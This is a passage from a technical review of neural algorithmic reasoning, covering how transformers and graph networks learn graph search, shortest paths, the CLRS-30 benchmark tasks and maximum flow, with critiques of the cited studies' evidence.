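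In a follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund found ways to teach the task to standard language models with ordinary next-token training. The original task remained unlearnable even with 100 million fresh examples of a nine-node graph, but several small changes made it learnable:

- hiding some of the correct earlier nodes during training
- setting the goal at any node of an arm, not just the last
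- mixing arms of different lengths
- training on trees with extra branches, then testing on the original graphs

All four changes give the network easier versions of the same problem. What it learns from finding a goal two steps from the start helps it find one five steps away. Changing the goal or the length of the arms doesn't stop the network from copying later nodes, so Frydenlund concludes that the missing intermediate problems matter more than the copying. This would also explain why Saparov and colleagues' transformers could learn to search with an ordinary objective, since their graphs varied in size and shape.

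Some of the failures suggest that choosing an arm isn't the hard part either. In one variant, the model first had to list each arm's first node with its last. It correctly identified both sets of nodes but usually couldn't match them, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the full task. Matching them requires only following edges, not choosing between branches. The remedies also worked less well as the arms became longer or more numerous.

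More data can help under a different training setup. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the graph description as well as the answer. Models that write from left to right could then learn the task, but the number of examples they needed rose steeply with graph size. Diffusion models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order, needed far fewer examples and worked backwards from the goal. When the researchers had both kinds of model produce only the first step, the difference disappeared.

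### Changing the training objective

If the network no longer learns anything useful from the later nodes, another remedy is to make it predict them before it sees the nodes in between. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with several outputs to predict the next token and one or more tokens after it at the same time. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, predicting two tokens ahead gave 100% accuracy with 500,000 training examples, while ordinary training stayed at 50%. Both models wrote their answers one token at a time, using only the first output.

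Huang and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer transformer on arms so short that the goal is two tokens ahead. The second output has to be the goal, which the question already contains, so the first layer learns to attend to it. The second layer then only has to find the node that leads to the goal. With ordinary training, the first layer gets no separate signal to do this. The advantage doesn't depend entirely on preventing copying. On trees that branch at every node, where copying is not enough, ordinary training improved with more data, but predicting several tokens remained better in most tests.

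Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, instead train the transformer to make its own internal vectors predictable. Let h(t) be its final vector after t tokens, and let x(t+1) be the next token. A small extra network F estimates the next vector:

ĥ(t+1) = F( h(t), x(t+1) )

The training loss adds two penalties to the usual one for wrong tokens. One measures the distance between ĥ(t+1) and the true h(t+1), and the other compares the token predictions that the two vectors produce. F has no access to the edge list, so it can predict well only if h(t) already contains what matters about the rest of the path. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the token and vector predictions are both perfect, h(t) holds all the information from earlier tokens that is relevant to later ones.

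During training, they applied F enough times to reach the goal. They used 200,000 examples for each of three graphs, which had 2 arms of 10 nodes, 5 arms of 5 nodes and 7 arms of 7 nodes, counting the start node in each arm. Accuracy was close to 100% on all three, where guessing would give 50%, 20% and 14%. None of the other methods they tested, including multi-token prediction, succeeded on all three.

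Teoh and colleagues left the transformer's architecture unchanged and needed F only during training. The finished model solves the task while still writing one token at a time from left to right, so neither the architecture nor the order of writing makes the task impossible. The failure comes from using the next-token objective on data that contain no easier versions of the problem, and an architecture that passes information only forwards makes it worse. The objective alone doesn't explain the failure, because Frydenlund kept it and succeeded on small graphs by changing the training examples.

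These remedies have little bearing on size generalisation. Teoh and colleagues' largest graph has 43 nodes, and they tested each model on the graph shape it had trained on. It is also unclear how far the lesson applies to large language models. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that when models are not allowed to write out intermediate steps, larger ones can handle more branches but can plan only slightly deeper. We would expect much the same result if the models had too few layers.

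### How errors add up

The argument about running a model accepts that training may have produced good next-token predictions. Suppose an answer has L tokens, and each is wrong with probability ε if all the earlier ones are right. The probability of a fully correct answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(all correct) = (1 − ε) · (1 − ε) · … · (1 − ε) = (1 − ε)^L

With 99% accuracy per step (ε = 0.01), the chance that a 50-step answer is correct is 0.99^50, or about 61%. For a 100-step answer, it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A network needs an error rate of about 0.05% per step to get 95% of 100-step answers right.

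*Faith and Fate*, by Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), is the early statement of this argument for transformers. They tested language models, including GPT-4, on multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and a dynamic-programming problem, and found that accuracy fell steeply as the problems grew. They also proved that, under assumptions about the error at each step, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan trace the underlying idea to work on imitation learning from well before transformers.

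In this calculation, the limit on length depends on the error rate. Accuracy falls to half after about 0.69/ε steps, which is 69 steps for an error rate of 1% and 693 for 0.1%. A model that makes a tenth as many errors can write answers about ten times as long with the same accuracy. A program that checks each step and goes back after a mistake could also help, as Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, if the model usually predicts the right step. It would not fix a model that can only guess the first node of a path-star graph.

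People often describe the formula as assuming independent errors. More precisely, it assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, in every problem, as long as no error has yet occurred. This assumption can fail in several ways:

- **Some steps are harder than others.** On the path-star task, nearly all the errors occur at the first choice, so accuracy is about 1/d however long the arms are.
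- **Some problems are harder than others.** Suppose a network errs on 10% of the steps in a tenth of all graphs and never errs on the rest. It also averages 99% per step, but it solves about 90% of 100-step problems instead of 37%.
- **A model may recover.** If a wrong intermediate result has a chance c of becoming right again at each step, accuracy levels off at c/(c + ε) instead of falling to zero. With ε at 1% and c at 4%, it levels off at 80%. A shortest path offers no such chance, because one wasted move makes the whole route too long.
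- **The error rate may rise as the answer gets longer.** *Planning with Transformers* (2026) proves that a constant rate is too optimistic if irrelevant text accumulates and makes each prediction worse.

The first three are reasons to measure where the errors occur before applying the formula. Longer answers have more chances to fail, even when the steps become more reliable. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) reports 57% accuracy in distribution and 49% on larger mazes. It suggests that the gap comes partly from these extra chances to fail and partly from unfamiliar junctions and corridors in the larger mazes. Errors can also build up across the repeated passes of a looped transformer.

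### Shortest paths on new maps and over longer distances

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, tested unfamiliar maps and longer paths separately. Their maps are grids with some edges removed. The training map is 50 by 40 nodes. The three test maps range from 30 by 30 to 50 by 50 and share no nodes with the training map.

An eight-layer transformer first learned all the maps from 10 million random walks. At that point, every path it wrote was valid, but none was a shortest path. The researchers then trained it on shortest paths of up to 20 moves from the training map alone. Each question included a start and a goal but not the map, and the transformer had to write the moves (north, south, east or west) without any intermediate reasoning.

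On the unseen maps, the transformer found a shortest path for more than 90% of pairs no farther apart than those in training. A small network trained to read the transformer's internal vectors could estimate the remaining distance to the goal, even on a new map. It chose the correct one of ten distance ranges up to 86% of the time. The transformer had therefore probably learned a general rule of moving closer to the goal, not just a collection of routes.

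Accuracy fell sharply on paths of more than 20 moves, on both the training map and the new ones. To find out why, Tong and colleagues split each long path into two parts short enough to be within the training range, and asked for each part separately.

| | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| A single part solved | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both parts solved | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path solved | 77.4% | 53.0% |
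| Whole path solved, given that both parts were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

If the model failed on long paths only because they offer more chances for error, it would solve a whole path about as often as it solves both parts. For paths of 31–40 moves, it solved both parts 79.6% of the time but the whole path only 53.0% of the time. In the formula, this drop is equivalent to nearly tripling the error rate per move. For paths of 21–30 moves, it is equivalent to raising that rate by about half.

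Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, meaning that the model becomes less reliable the more times in a row it has to apply a learned rule. The measurements rule out a constant error rate, but they don't establish that repetition is the cause. The goal in a long question is also farther away than any in the shortest-path training. If the model chooses moves by estimating the remaining distance, it may go wrong at the first move because it has never learned to estimate such distances. Answer length alone is a less likely cause, since the random walks in the first stage of training were even longer. Checking whether the errors come early or late in the long answers would help to decide between repetition and distance as the cause.

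Accuracy on new maps depended heavily on the choice of training data. With a small, fixed number of examples, using a different pair of nodes for each example gave 94% accuracy, while using fewer pairs with 32 solutions each gave 82%. Including many different nodes also mattered. When the training pairs covered 4% of the map's nodes, combining those nodes in more ways raised accuracy from 8% to only 29%. When they covered 32%, it raised accuracy from 47% to 91%.

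These choices didn't solve the problem with longer paths, but a few longer examples did help. Adding paths of 32 or 34 moves, equal to about 1% of the training data, raised accuracy on 30-move paths to nearly 90%. Paths of 22 or 24 moves helped little even in much larger numbers, and paths of 80 moves made accuracy worse. Adding slightly longer paths helps when the target length is known, because it brings that length within the training range, but it doesn't teach the model to handle paths longer than any it has seen.

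The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives a reward of 1 for a shortest path and 0 for anything else. This kept accuracy stable over many passes through the data, whereas ordinary training eventually overfitted. But it never beat the best model from ordinary training on new maps or longer paths, and the two kinds of model made similar mistakes.

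Tong and colleagues generated ten answers to each question and chose either the most common or the shortest. Both kinds of model improved, but accuracy still fell with length much as before. If each answer had an independent 53% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The model therefore probably fails repeatedly on the same pairs of nodes, although the shortest answer could also be one that stops before the goal.

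## Does imitating an algorithm's steps work across the textbook?

Bellman–Ford suits a graph network unusually well, so success on it may not carry over to other algorithms. CLRS-30, a benchmark by Veličković and colleagues, tests thirty algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Between 2022 and 2026, the best average score on its larger inputs rose from 52% to 97%. But the networks with the best recent scores trained mostly on final answers alone, so their success doesn't show that imitating an algorithm's steps works.

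### What the benchmark contains

The benchmark includes thirty of 94 candidate algorithms and data structures from the textbook. It excludes NP-hard problems, tasks with numerical answers, standalone data structures, and algorithms such as merge sort that need extra memory. The thirty include twelve graph algorithms and methods for sorting, searching, scheduling, string matching and geometry. The benchmark represents every input as a graph, with each number in a list or letter in a string as a node.

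Four of the algorithms find shortest paths. Bellman–Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm start from a single source, and a third does the same on directed graphs without cycles. Floyd–Warshall finds the distance between every pair of nodes. In each round, it allows paths to pass through one more node, k:

d(i,j) ← the smaller of d(i,j) and d(i,k) + d(k,j)

The benchmark has no flow or parsing task. The closest relative of CYK is matrix-chain ordering, which looks for the cheapest way to multiply a row of matrices. Different bracketings give the same product but can take very different amounts of arithmetic. The lowest cost for matrices i to j is

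C(i,j) = min over k of ( C(i,k) + C(k+1,j) + the cost of multiplying the two results )

Like the CYK parsing algorithm, the algorithm for matrix-chain ordering fills one cell for every stretch of the input and tries every place to split that stretch. But each of its cells holds only a cost and the best split, whereas a CYK cell holds a set of grammar symbols. A network that learns matrix-chain ordering may therefore not have learned enough to parse.

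For most tasks, the training set has 1,000 examples with 16 items each, and the test set has 32 examples with 64 items each. The score counts individual predictions, such as one node's predecessor, not whole answers.

### Which algorithms were easy and which were hard

In *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022) trained a single network on all thirty algorithms. On average, it matched networks of the same general design that they had trained on one algorithm each. For each task, the table compares the single-algorithm network with the best of the benchmark's five original networks.

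| Algorithm | Best original network | Ibarz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman–Ford | 93.0% | 97.4% |
| Dijkstra | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Matrix-chain ordering | 83.9% | 91.7% |
| Floyd–Warshall | 28.8% | 48.5% |
| Depth-first search | 13.4% | 47.8% |
| Quickselect (finds the item of a given rank) | 4.4% | 0.5% |

Veličković and colleagues observed that their networks did best on algorithms that take few steps for the size of the input, such as Bellman–Ford. The networks did poorly on long sequential procedures, such as depth-first search, and on recursive ones, such as quickselect.

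Floyd–Warshall probably scored badly for another reason. It stores a number for every pair of nodes, while an ordinary graph network passes messages only between single nodes. Ibarz and colleagues added a step that computes a vector for each pair:

h(i,j) ← φ( max over k of ψ(i,j,k) )

The small network ψ combines information about three nodes and the edges between them, and φ converts the result into the vector for a pair of those nodes. The score rose by 20 points, but the training data and several other parts of the network had also changed.

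*FloydNet* (Yu, Zeng and Ye, 2026) describes a network whose main memory is one vector per ordered pair of nodes. To update a pair, the network uses attention to combine candidates that pass through each possible middle node. It averaged 96.64% over the thirty algorithms, and the paper reports a score above 95% on Floyd–Warshall, about twice that of the 2022 network. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) uses a similar design and averaged 97.04% with one network per algorithm and 97.20% with one network for all thirty. Both designs need computation proportional to n³ in every layer.

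These results support algorithmic alignment, the idea that a network's parts should match the algorithm's steps, and suggest that the network's memory should match the algorithm's too. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the original networks scored around 80% on matrix-chain ordering without keeping a vector for each pair, even though that algorithm also fills a table of pairs.

### Test scores that mislead

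Part of the measured failure comes from how the benchmark numbers its nodes. Node i of n has the position label (i − 1)/n, so neighbouring labels are 1/16 apart in the 16-node training graphs and 1/64 apart in the 64-node test graphs. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues tested a network that performed depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs. It failed when given the first 16 nodes of a 64-node graph with their original labels, although this graph was no larger than those it had trained on.

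As a remedy, they replaced the labels on about half the training graphs with random numbers in increasing order. This raised average accuracy over seven tasks that depend on node order from 60.5% to 66.2%. Accuracy on matrix-chain ordering rose from 80.7% to 92.1%, but accuracy on depth-first search rose only from 25.4% to 31.7%, so the labels caused much of the error on the first task and little of it on the second. Ibarz and colleagues also used random labels at about the same time.

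Larger test graphs also have more edges per node. The benchmark usually joins each pair of nodes with probability one half, so a node has about 8 neighbours in training and 32 in testing. Mahdavi and colleagues separated the two changes by doubling either the number of nodes or the number of neighbours. Scores on depth-first search were 81.8% with more nodes and 98.9% with more neighbours. On Floyd–Warshall they were 64.5% and 52.0%, so the extra neighbours did more harm there.

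The benchmark can also make a network look better than it is. A bridge is an edge whose removal splits a connected graph in two. Mahdavi and colleagues' best network scored 98% on the benchmark's bridge-finding task, where most bridges lie on chains hanging off the main part of the graph. They then built 1,000 pairs of graphs, with two dense clusters in each graph. In each pair, one edge joined the clusters in the first graph and two joined them in the second, so only the first had a bridge between them. The network judged both graphs correctly in 7 pairs, compared with about 250 expected from random guessing.

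Bellman–Ford scores can mislead in the same way, because dense random graphs contain few long paths. Mohsenvand tested networks on a map of 250 towns, some of them 63 roads from the source. No training graph could have a path of more than 15 roads. Three separately trained networks of the design that averages 97.04% on the benchmark gave the right predecessor for only 58, 27 and 137 towns. All the towns they got wrong were at least 27 roads from the source.

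### Why accuracy falls with size

Mohsenvand attributes the loss of accuracy in attention-based networks to several causes. One is that attention spreads its weight over more items as the input grows. If the correct item's score is 3 higher than every other item's, attention gives it about 20 times (e³) as much weight as each of the others. It gets 57% of the total weight when there are 15 other items, but only 24% when there are 63.

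Taking the highest-scoring item outright removes this problem, but learned scores may be too imprecise to rank a large set. Mohsenvand trained networks to pick the item with the highest priority from sets of at most 16. Each item also belonged to a class, and the networks learned to add a slightly different amount to the scores of each class. The differences were only a few thousandths of the priority range, which hardly matters with 16 items. With 4,096 items, many priorities are closer together than that, and the highest-scoring item was the right one only 36.3% of the time.

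Small errors in a node's or pair's vector also carry over from each round to the next. On depth-first search, the correct parent scored about 15 above the best alternative at the depths seen in training. Deeper in the search tree, this margin fell to between −0.6 and 4.4, and the network chooses the wrong parent when the margin is negative.

Other errors come from the training data or from training itself. One benchmark task is to find strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes in a directed graph that can all reach one another. Small training graphs rarely contain the difficult cases. Mohsenvand ran several saved networks on slightly altered small graphs and added the graphs on which their outputs differed to the training data. The score rose from 90.0% to 97.1%.

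The optimal search tree task is more worrying for parsing because, like parsing, it combines the best answers for shorter stretches of a list. Mohsenvand lists it among the tasks with the largest remaining errors and attributes the failure to gradient descent not finding the recurrence.

### Do hints teach the algorithm?

Veličković and colleagues considered hints essential for progress, because answers alone may not reveal which algorithm produced them. Breadth-first and depth-first search, for example, give the same predecessors on every tree. Critics object that hints force a parallel network to reproduce a sequential procedure, even when the network could reach the answer another way.

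Mahdavi and colleagues trained three of the original network designs with and without hints. Removing hints raised the networks' average scores from 51.0% to 60.0%, from 52.3% to 57.0% and from 44.7% to 49.5%. It improved 22 of the first network's 30 scores.

This comparison is inconclusive because the original networks trained partly on true hints, which they lacked at test time. When Ibarz and colleagues removed improvements from their joint network one at a time, bringing back the true hints hurt performance most. Their improved networks trained with hints and averaged 76.0%, compared with 60.0% for Mahdavi and colleagues' networks without hints, although the networks also differed in other ways.

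FloydNet, a newer design, was tested both with and without hints. Removing hints improved results on most tasks and on inputs of up to 256 items. Hints still helped on some tasks, since Mohsenvand notes that ten of FloydNet's thirty published scores come from runs with hints. Mohsenvand's own networks used no hints and averaged 2.2 points more than FloydNet's runs without them.

A network trained without hints, only on answers, can do well on all four of the benchmark's sorting algorithms without following any of them. Mahdavi and colleagues count only 24 distinct tasks once the hints are removed. High scores clearly don't require hints, but the scores of networks trained without them can't show whether imitation works.

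A network trained with hints may still learn to produce the answer without learning the hints. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the benchmark's standard network on insertion sort. Its error on the final answer fell quickly, but its error on the hints barely fell over the 1,000 training steps they plotted. Training on the benchmark normally runs for 10,000 steps, so the network might have learned the hints later.

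They also decoded a final answer from the network's vectors after each step. For 32 of 64 lists, the answer was already sorted at step 4. Insertion sort needed at least 14 steps on every list, so the network had apparently learned another way to sort.

### Forcing the network into discrete states

One way to make a network follow an algorithm is to allow each node only a few states. After every round, the network converts each node's vector into one of these states, which removes small errors before they build up. If the number of states is fixed and each update depends on a few of them, the network has only finitely many cases to learn, however long the input.

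Mylonas and Spyropoulos built such a network for insertion sort, which moves each new value left until the value before it is no larger. To insert the 3 in the list 2, 5, 3, the algorithm swaps 3 with 5, compares it with 2 and stops. Each position in the list is a node joined only to its neighbours. Its state records its role, such as being the left or right side of the current comparison. A separate part of the network moves the values, using a gate g on each link:

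new value at v = Σ g(u→v) · (value at u) + ( 1 − Σ g(u→v) ) · (value at v)

At test time every gate is 0 or 1. When the gates in both directions between two neighbours are 1, the neighbours swap values, and when all the gates into a node are 0, it keeps its value. The network never calculates a new number, so the values can't drift.

Trained only on lists of length 16, the network sorted every test list of length 64 and 128. But the researchers had supplied a great deal by hand:

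- They chose the chain of nodes and the six possible states.
- They gave the network the result of every comparison between neighbours.
- They trained it on the correct states and values at every step, always starting from the correct previous step.
- They added an extra node that reads the whole list, and trained it to recognise when the current value had reached its place.

The final item, separate training for the extra node, was essential. Without it, the network sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16, although it had access to all the information it needed. Discrete states made the algorithm reliable on longer lists once detailed supervision had taught the network every transition, but they did not make the algorithm easy to find.

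Other discrete networks show a similar trade-off. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) reports that a network by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova scores 100% on several CLRS-30 problems, but finds that the approach generalises poorly to optimisation problems that require approximate answers. According to Mohsenvand, that network learns its states from hints, and without them it labels only 79% of nodes correctly in breadth-first search on 64-node graphs.

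Mohsenvand also built a discrete version that needs no hints. It counts the middle nodes that pass learned tests and carries forward only the yes-or-no results of comparisons. It was right on every test input for 9 of the 12 tasks whose answers depend only on how numbers compare. It also found every predecessor on the 250-town map, but there a fixed rule added up the road lengths. Because the network had not learned the arithmetic, Mohsenvand reports such tasks separately.

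### Why not just run the algorithm?

The position paper *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor* (He, Nerem and colleagues, March 2026) argues that good scores on problems like these don't by themselves justify the research. The researchers want every paper in the field to answer "why not just run the algorithm?" and to support its answer with evidence. Several of them work on the field's theory, including Nerem and Wittig, who helped prove that networks can learn Bellman–Ford.

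He and colleagues accept that a learned procedure is hard to justify when an efficient, exact algorithm exists and its input is available. They see a better case for learning one when the input is noisy or another network has to infer it. For example, a program might have to find the easiest route across a video-game map from an image, without knowing how hard each kind of terrain is to cross.

Even then, the program can learn to estimate the costs and pass them to an exact solver. The usual objection is that the solver receives only one number for each cost, so it loses information that a learned network could use. Ong (2023), in *Probing the foundations of neural algorithmic reasoning*, tested this on the video-game task and found that networks trained to imitate the algorithm did not overcome this supposed bottleneck. Running several copies of the exact algorithm in parallel did, and it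 kept the guarantee of correctness. This is only one synthetic task, but it is the kind of comparison that He and colleagues want.

They criticise the theory for offering few guarantees about correctness, generalisation or failure. Besides proofs that a network can express an algorithm, they want proofs that a network with a low enough training loss computes nearly the right answer on new inputs, and that gradient descent reaches such a loss. The Bellman–Ford theorems prove the claim about new inputs but not the one about gradient descent.

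They object that most benchmarks measure only the accuracy of the final answer, usually on larger versions of the training inputs. They propose varying the shape of the graph, the number of reasoning steps and the format of the input separately. They also want researchers to report running time and how often an answer breaks the problem's rules, and to compare their networks with the strongest alternatives, including exact solvers.

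## Does it work for maximum flow and minimum cut?

Researchers have tested trained networks on maximum flow far less than on shortest paths. The CLRS benchmark leaves the problem out, and most of the evidence on networks that imitate a flow algorithm comes from two studies. Georgiev and Liò (2020), in *Neural Bipartite Matching*, reported almost perfect results, but an ordinary program ran the algorithm's main loop and checked the network's output. Numeroso, Bacciu and Veličković (2023), in *Dual Algorithmic Reasoning*, had a network output the flow itself, but needed hand-written code to turn that output into a valid flow. Other researchers use a prediction only as a starting point for an exact algorithm.

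### Why flow is harder to imitate

Bellman–Ford repeats a single update, while Ford–Fulkerson alternates between two steps. It searches for an augmenting path, which can take many rounds of Bellman–Ford, and then changes the flow along that path by the smallest residual capacity on it. On a long path, a graph network needs many rounds to pass this number to every edge. A mistake in either step also affects every later search.

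The hints, the intermediate steps used as training targets, are also ambiguous. Several augmenting paths often exist at once, and training on one penalises the network for finding another that is just as good. Georgiev and Liò had this problem when they trained on breadth-first and depth-first search. They solved it by giving every edge a random weight in addition to its capacity and training the network to find the path with the lowest total weight, which is almost always unique and can be found with Bellman–Ford.

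The predicted flow must also respect capacities and conservation. A neural network can check capacities one edge at a time, but it can't check conservation that way. Numeroso (2024), in *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks*, adds that the network has to identify the minimum-cut edges, which limit the flow, and that the input doesn't mark them. Learning a related algorithm at the same time helped with shortest paths, but it is unclear which other algorithm involves identifying these edges.

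Hertrich and Sering showed that a network of reasonable size can compute maximum flow exactly. Such a network probably has to be deep, though, because the problem is P-complete.

### Ford–Fulkerson for bipartite matching

A bipartite graph has two groups of nodes, such as workers and jobs, with edges only between the groups. The matching problem is to pair as many workers as possible with jobs they can do, using each worker and each job at most once. To turn this into a flow problem, one adds a source with an edge to every worker and a sink with an edge from every job, and gives every edge a capacity of 1. The maximum flow then equals the largest possible number of pairs.

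The algorithm may have to undo a pairing. Suppose worker 1 can do jobs A and B, but worker 2 can only do A. If the first path pairs worker 1 with A, the next path runs from worker 2 to A, back to worker 1 and on to B. This moves worker 1 to B and gives A to worker 2.

Georgiev and Liò trained graph networks on 300 bipartite graphs with 8 nodes in each group and tested them on graphs with up to 64 in each. They counted a run as correct only if it found the maximum for the whole graph, which is stricter than scoring each node separately. The table shows results for a network that aggregates by maximum, under different stopping rules.

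| When the algorithm stops | 8 per group | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one failed search | 97% | 90% | 97.8% | 100% |
| After three failed searches in a row | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| After five failed searches in a row | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| When the network judges the sink unreachable | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

Another design, which combines several aggregation functions, scored 100% at every size, but a version that included the standard deviation among those functions scored only 92.8% on graphs with 16 nodes per group.

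Much of the algorithm ran outside the network. An ordinary program ran the main loop and rejected any path that used an edge with no capacity left. After each rejection, it drew new random weights and ran the network again. With the rules that count failed searches, the network only found paths, because every edge on a valid path has a capacity of 1 and the update is always the same.

With the last rule in the table, the network also had to find the smallest capacity on the path and update the edges. The program hid the edges that were not on the path, calculated the correct values itself and stopped the run if the network got a nonzero capacity wrong. Because of these checks, a mistake by the network could make the flow too small but never invalid. Replacing the network with exact code in these two steps changed the accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

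The network had learned these two steps from random walks of length five with capacities from 1 to 10. The matching tests use only capacities of 0 and 1, so they barely test whether it could do the arithmetic for a general flow problem.

The larger graphs may also have been easier, although Georgiev and Liò don't discuss this. They joined each possible pair with probability 1/4, so a worker has an average of 2 suitable jobs when there are 8 jobs in total, and 16 when there are 64. The chance that a worker has no suitable job falls from about 10% to about one in 100 million. Short augmenting paths should therefore be common in the larger graphs, which would explain why the network that stopped after one failed search did better with 64 nodes per group than with 16. Georgiev and Liò also varied the edge probability from 1/5 to 3/4 and found an average accuracy above 99.7%, but only on graphs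 with up to 16 nodes per group. They did not test large graphs with few edges, where augmenting paths can be long.

### Learning the flow and the cut together

Numeroso and colleagues worked with general graphs and trained a network to output the minimum cut as well as the flow. Many optimisation problems have a dual, a second problem whose solution limits how good a solution to the first can be. The dual of maximum flow is minimum cut, and the two have the same value. Every maximum flow fills the edges of the minimum cut to capacity, so finding the cut also gives the flow along those edges.

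The network contains two smaller graph networks, one for each part of Ford–Fulkerson. The path-finding network carries out Bellman–Ford steps and outputs a predecessor for every node. The flow network receives the resulting path and outputs a new flow, along with a binary label for each node's side of the cut. The new flow then becomes part of the input for the next step.

A fixed formula keeps the flow within the capacities. If r(u,v) is the raw output for the pair of nodes u and v, and c(u,v) is the capacity of the edge, then

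flow(u,v) = c(u,v) · tanh( r(u,v) − r(v,u) )

The subtraction makes flow from u to v count as negative flow from v to u. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so the flow can't exceed the capacity. For example, if the capacity is 4 and the difference is 0.55, tanh gives about 0.5 and the flow is about 2. Since tanh approaches 1 but never reaches it, the network can nearly fill an edge but never completely.

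Conservation is harder to enforce. Numeroso sees no clear way to do it inside a network trained by gradient descent, so a hand-written procedure repairs the flow after the network has finished. The procedure returns surplus flow to the source when a node receives more than it sends on, and reduces the node's flow towards the sink when it sends on more than it receives. These changes can push some edges over their capacity, so the procedure reduces the flow on paths from the source until no violations remain. The result is a valid flow, but it may not be a maximum because the procedure doesn't look for ways to increase it. Numeroso and colleagues show that the repair removes the conservation errors, but they report accuracy only for the flow before the repair.

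The training set had 1,000 graphs with 16 nodes each, and the test set had 128 graphs with 64 nodes each. Each graph has two communities. An edge joins two nodes with probability 0.75 if they are in the same community and 0.05 otherwise. The table shows results for the best design tested, which aggregates by taking the maximum. The error per edge is the average absolute difference from the correct flow. The error in total flow compares the correct total with the amount leaving the source or the amount entering the sink, whichever is larger.

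| Training | Error per edge, 16 nodes | Error per edge, 64 nodes | Error in total flow, 64 nodes | Cut accuracy, 64 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow and cut together | 0.183 | 0.234 | 0.34 | 100% |
| Cut first, then flow | 0.189 | 0.256 | 7.58 | 61% |
| Flow only | 0.218 | 0.266 | 7.86 | |
| Flow, without imitating the algorithm | 0.256 | 0.314 | | |
| Random values | 0.553 | 0.740 | | 50% |

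Imitating the algorithm reduced the error per edge, and learning the cut at the same time reduced it further. The error in total flow fell much more. This improvement seems to depend on predicting the cut correctly. When a separate part of the network learned the cut first, cut accuracy fell from 98% on 16 nodes to 61% on 64, and the total flow was almost as inaccurate as with no cut. When the researchers replaced the maximum in this version with an average, cut accuracy was 100% and the error in total flow was only 0.38.

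### What a perfect cut score can show

A perfect score on graphs four times larger than those in training is impressive only if the cuts are hard to find. The following estimate, which Numeroso and colleagues do not make, suggests that most of them are not. Suppose the two communities are equally large and contain one terminal each, the source in one and the sink in the other. A cut could separate the two communities, or it could isolate the source or the sink from everything else. On average, these cuts cross the following numbers of edges:

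| Nodes in the graph | Cut between the communities | Cut around the source or sink alone |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 · 8 · 0.05 = 3.2 | 7 · 0.75 + 8 · 0.05 = 5.65 |
| 64 | 32 · 32 · 0.05 = 51.2 | 31 · 0.75 + 32 · 0.05 = 24.85 |

Every edge's capacity is drawn from the same distribution, so a cut with far fewer edges nearly always has less total capacity. The minimum cut usually runs between the communities on 16 nodes, but on 64 nodes it almost always isolates the source or the sink, whichever has less total capacity on its edges. If the source and the sink are in the same community, a cut between the communities doesn't separate them, and the minimum cut usually isolates one of them at both sizes.

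Numeroso and colleagues do not say where they placed the source and sink in these graphs, and this information isn't in Numeroso's thesis either. The *Official code for the paper Dual Algorithmic Reasoning* includes the settings for generating the data, so someone could recreate the graphs and check.

If the communities are about equal in size, most cuts in the 64-node test separate just the source or just the sink from the rest of the graph, wherever the two are placed. The network has to work out which of them has less capacity around it, then group all the remaining nodes with the other one. This still tests generalisation, because a network that had only learned to separate the communities would get about half the nodes wrong. But it doesn't show that the network can find a bottleneck in the middle of a large graph.

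Networks that aggregate by maximum also scored exactly 100%, which is a little puzzling because comparing the capacity around two nodes requires adding up many edges, and that is awkward for them. They may have found the cut by following the algorithm, which can stop once every edge leaving the source or entering the sink is full. Or the correct answers in the test may follow a simpler pattern than this estimate assumes. Reporting how many nodes are on the smaller side of each cut would help to settle this.

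Cuts around a single node would also explain why learning the cut reduced the error in total flow by 96% but the error per edge by only 12%. A 64-node graph of this kind has about 795 edges. If the minimum cut isolates the source, the roughly 25 edges at the source must be full, and their capacities add up to the maximum flow. The cut doesn't determine how the flow crosses the other 770 edges, and often many different routes give the same total. Numeroso and colleagues compare each prediction with only one of the possible maximum flows, so some of the remaining error per edge may not be a real fault.

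### Results on other graphs

The networks did much worse on 64-node bipartite graphs with capacities of 0 or 1, a kind of graph they had not trained on. Random values give an error of 1.00 per edge, and a network trained without the algorithm has an error of 0.78. The table shows the errors for four designs, which pass messages either along the graph's edges and the predicted path or between all pairs of nodes.

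| Messages | Aggregation | Flow only | Flow and cut together | Cut first, then flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along edges | Maximum | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Along edges | Average | 1.09 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| All pairs | Maximum | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| All pairs | Average | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

Two of the four designs did slightly worse when they learned flow and cut together, and one of those two did worse than random values. Numeroso and colleagues nevertheless describe the networks that learn the cut as consistently better. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For the best design, learning the cut reduced the error by 0.07, while the standard deviation over five runs was more than 0.2.

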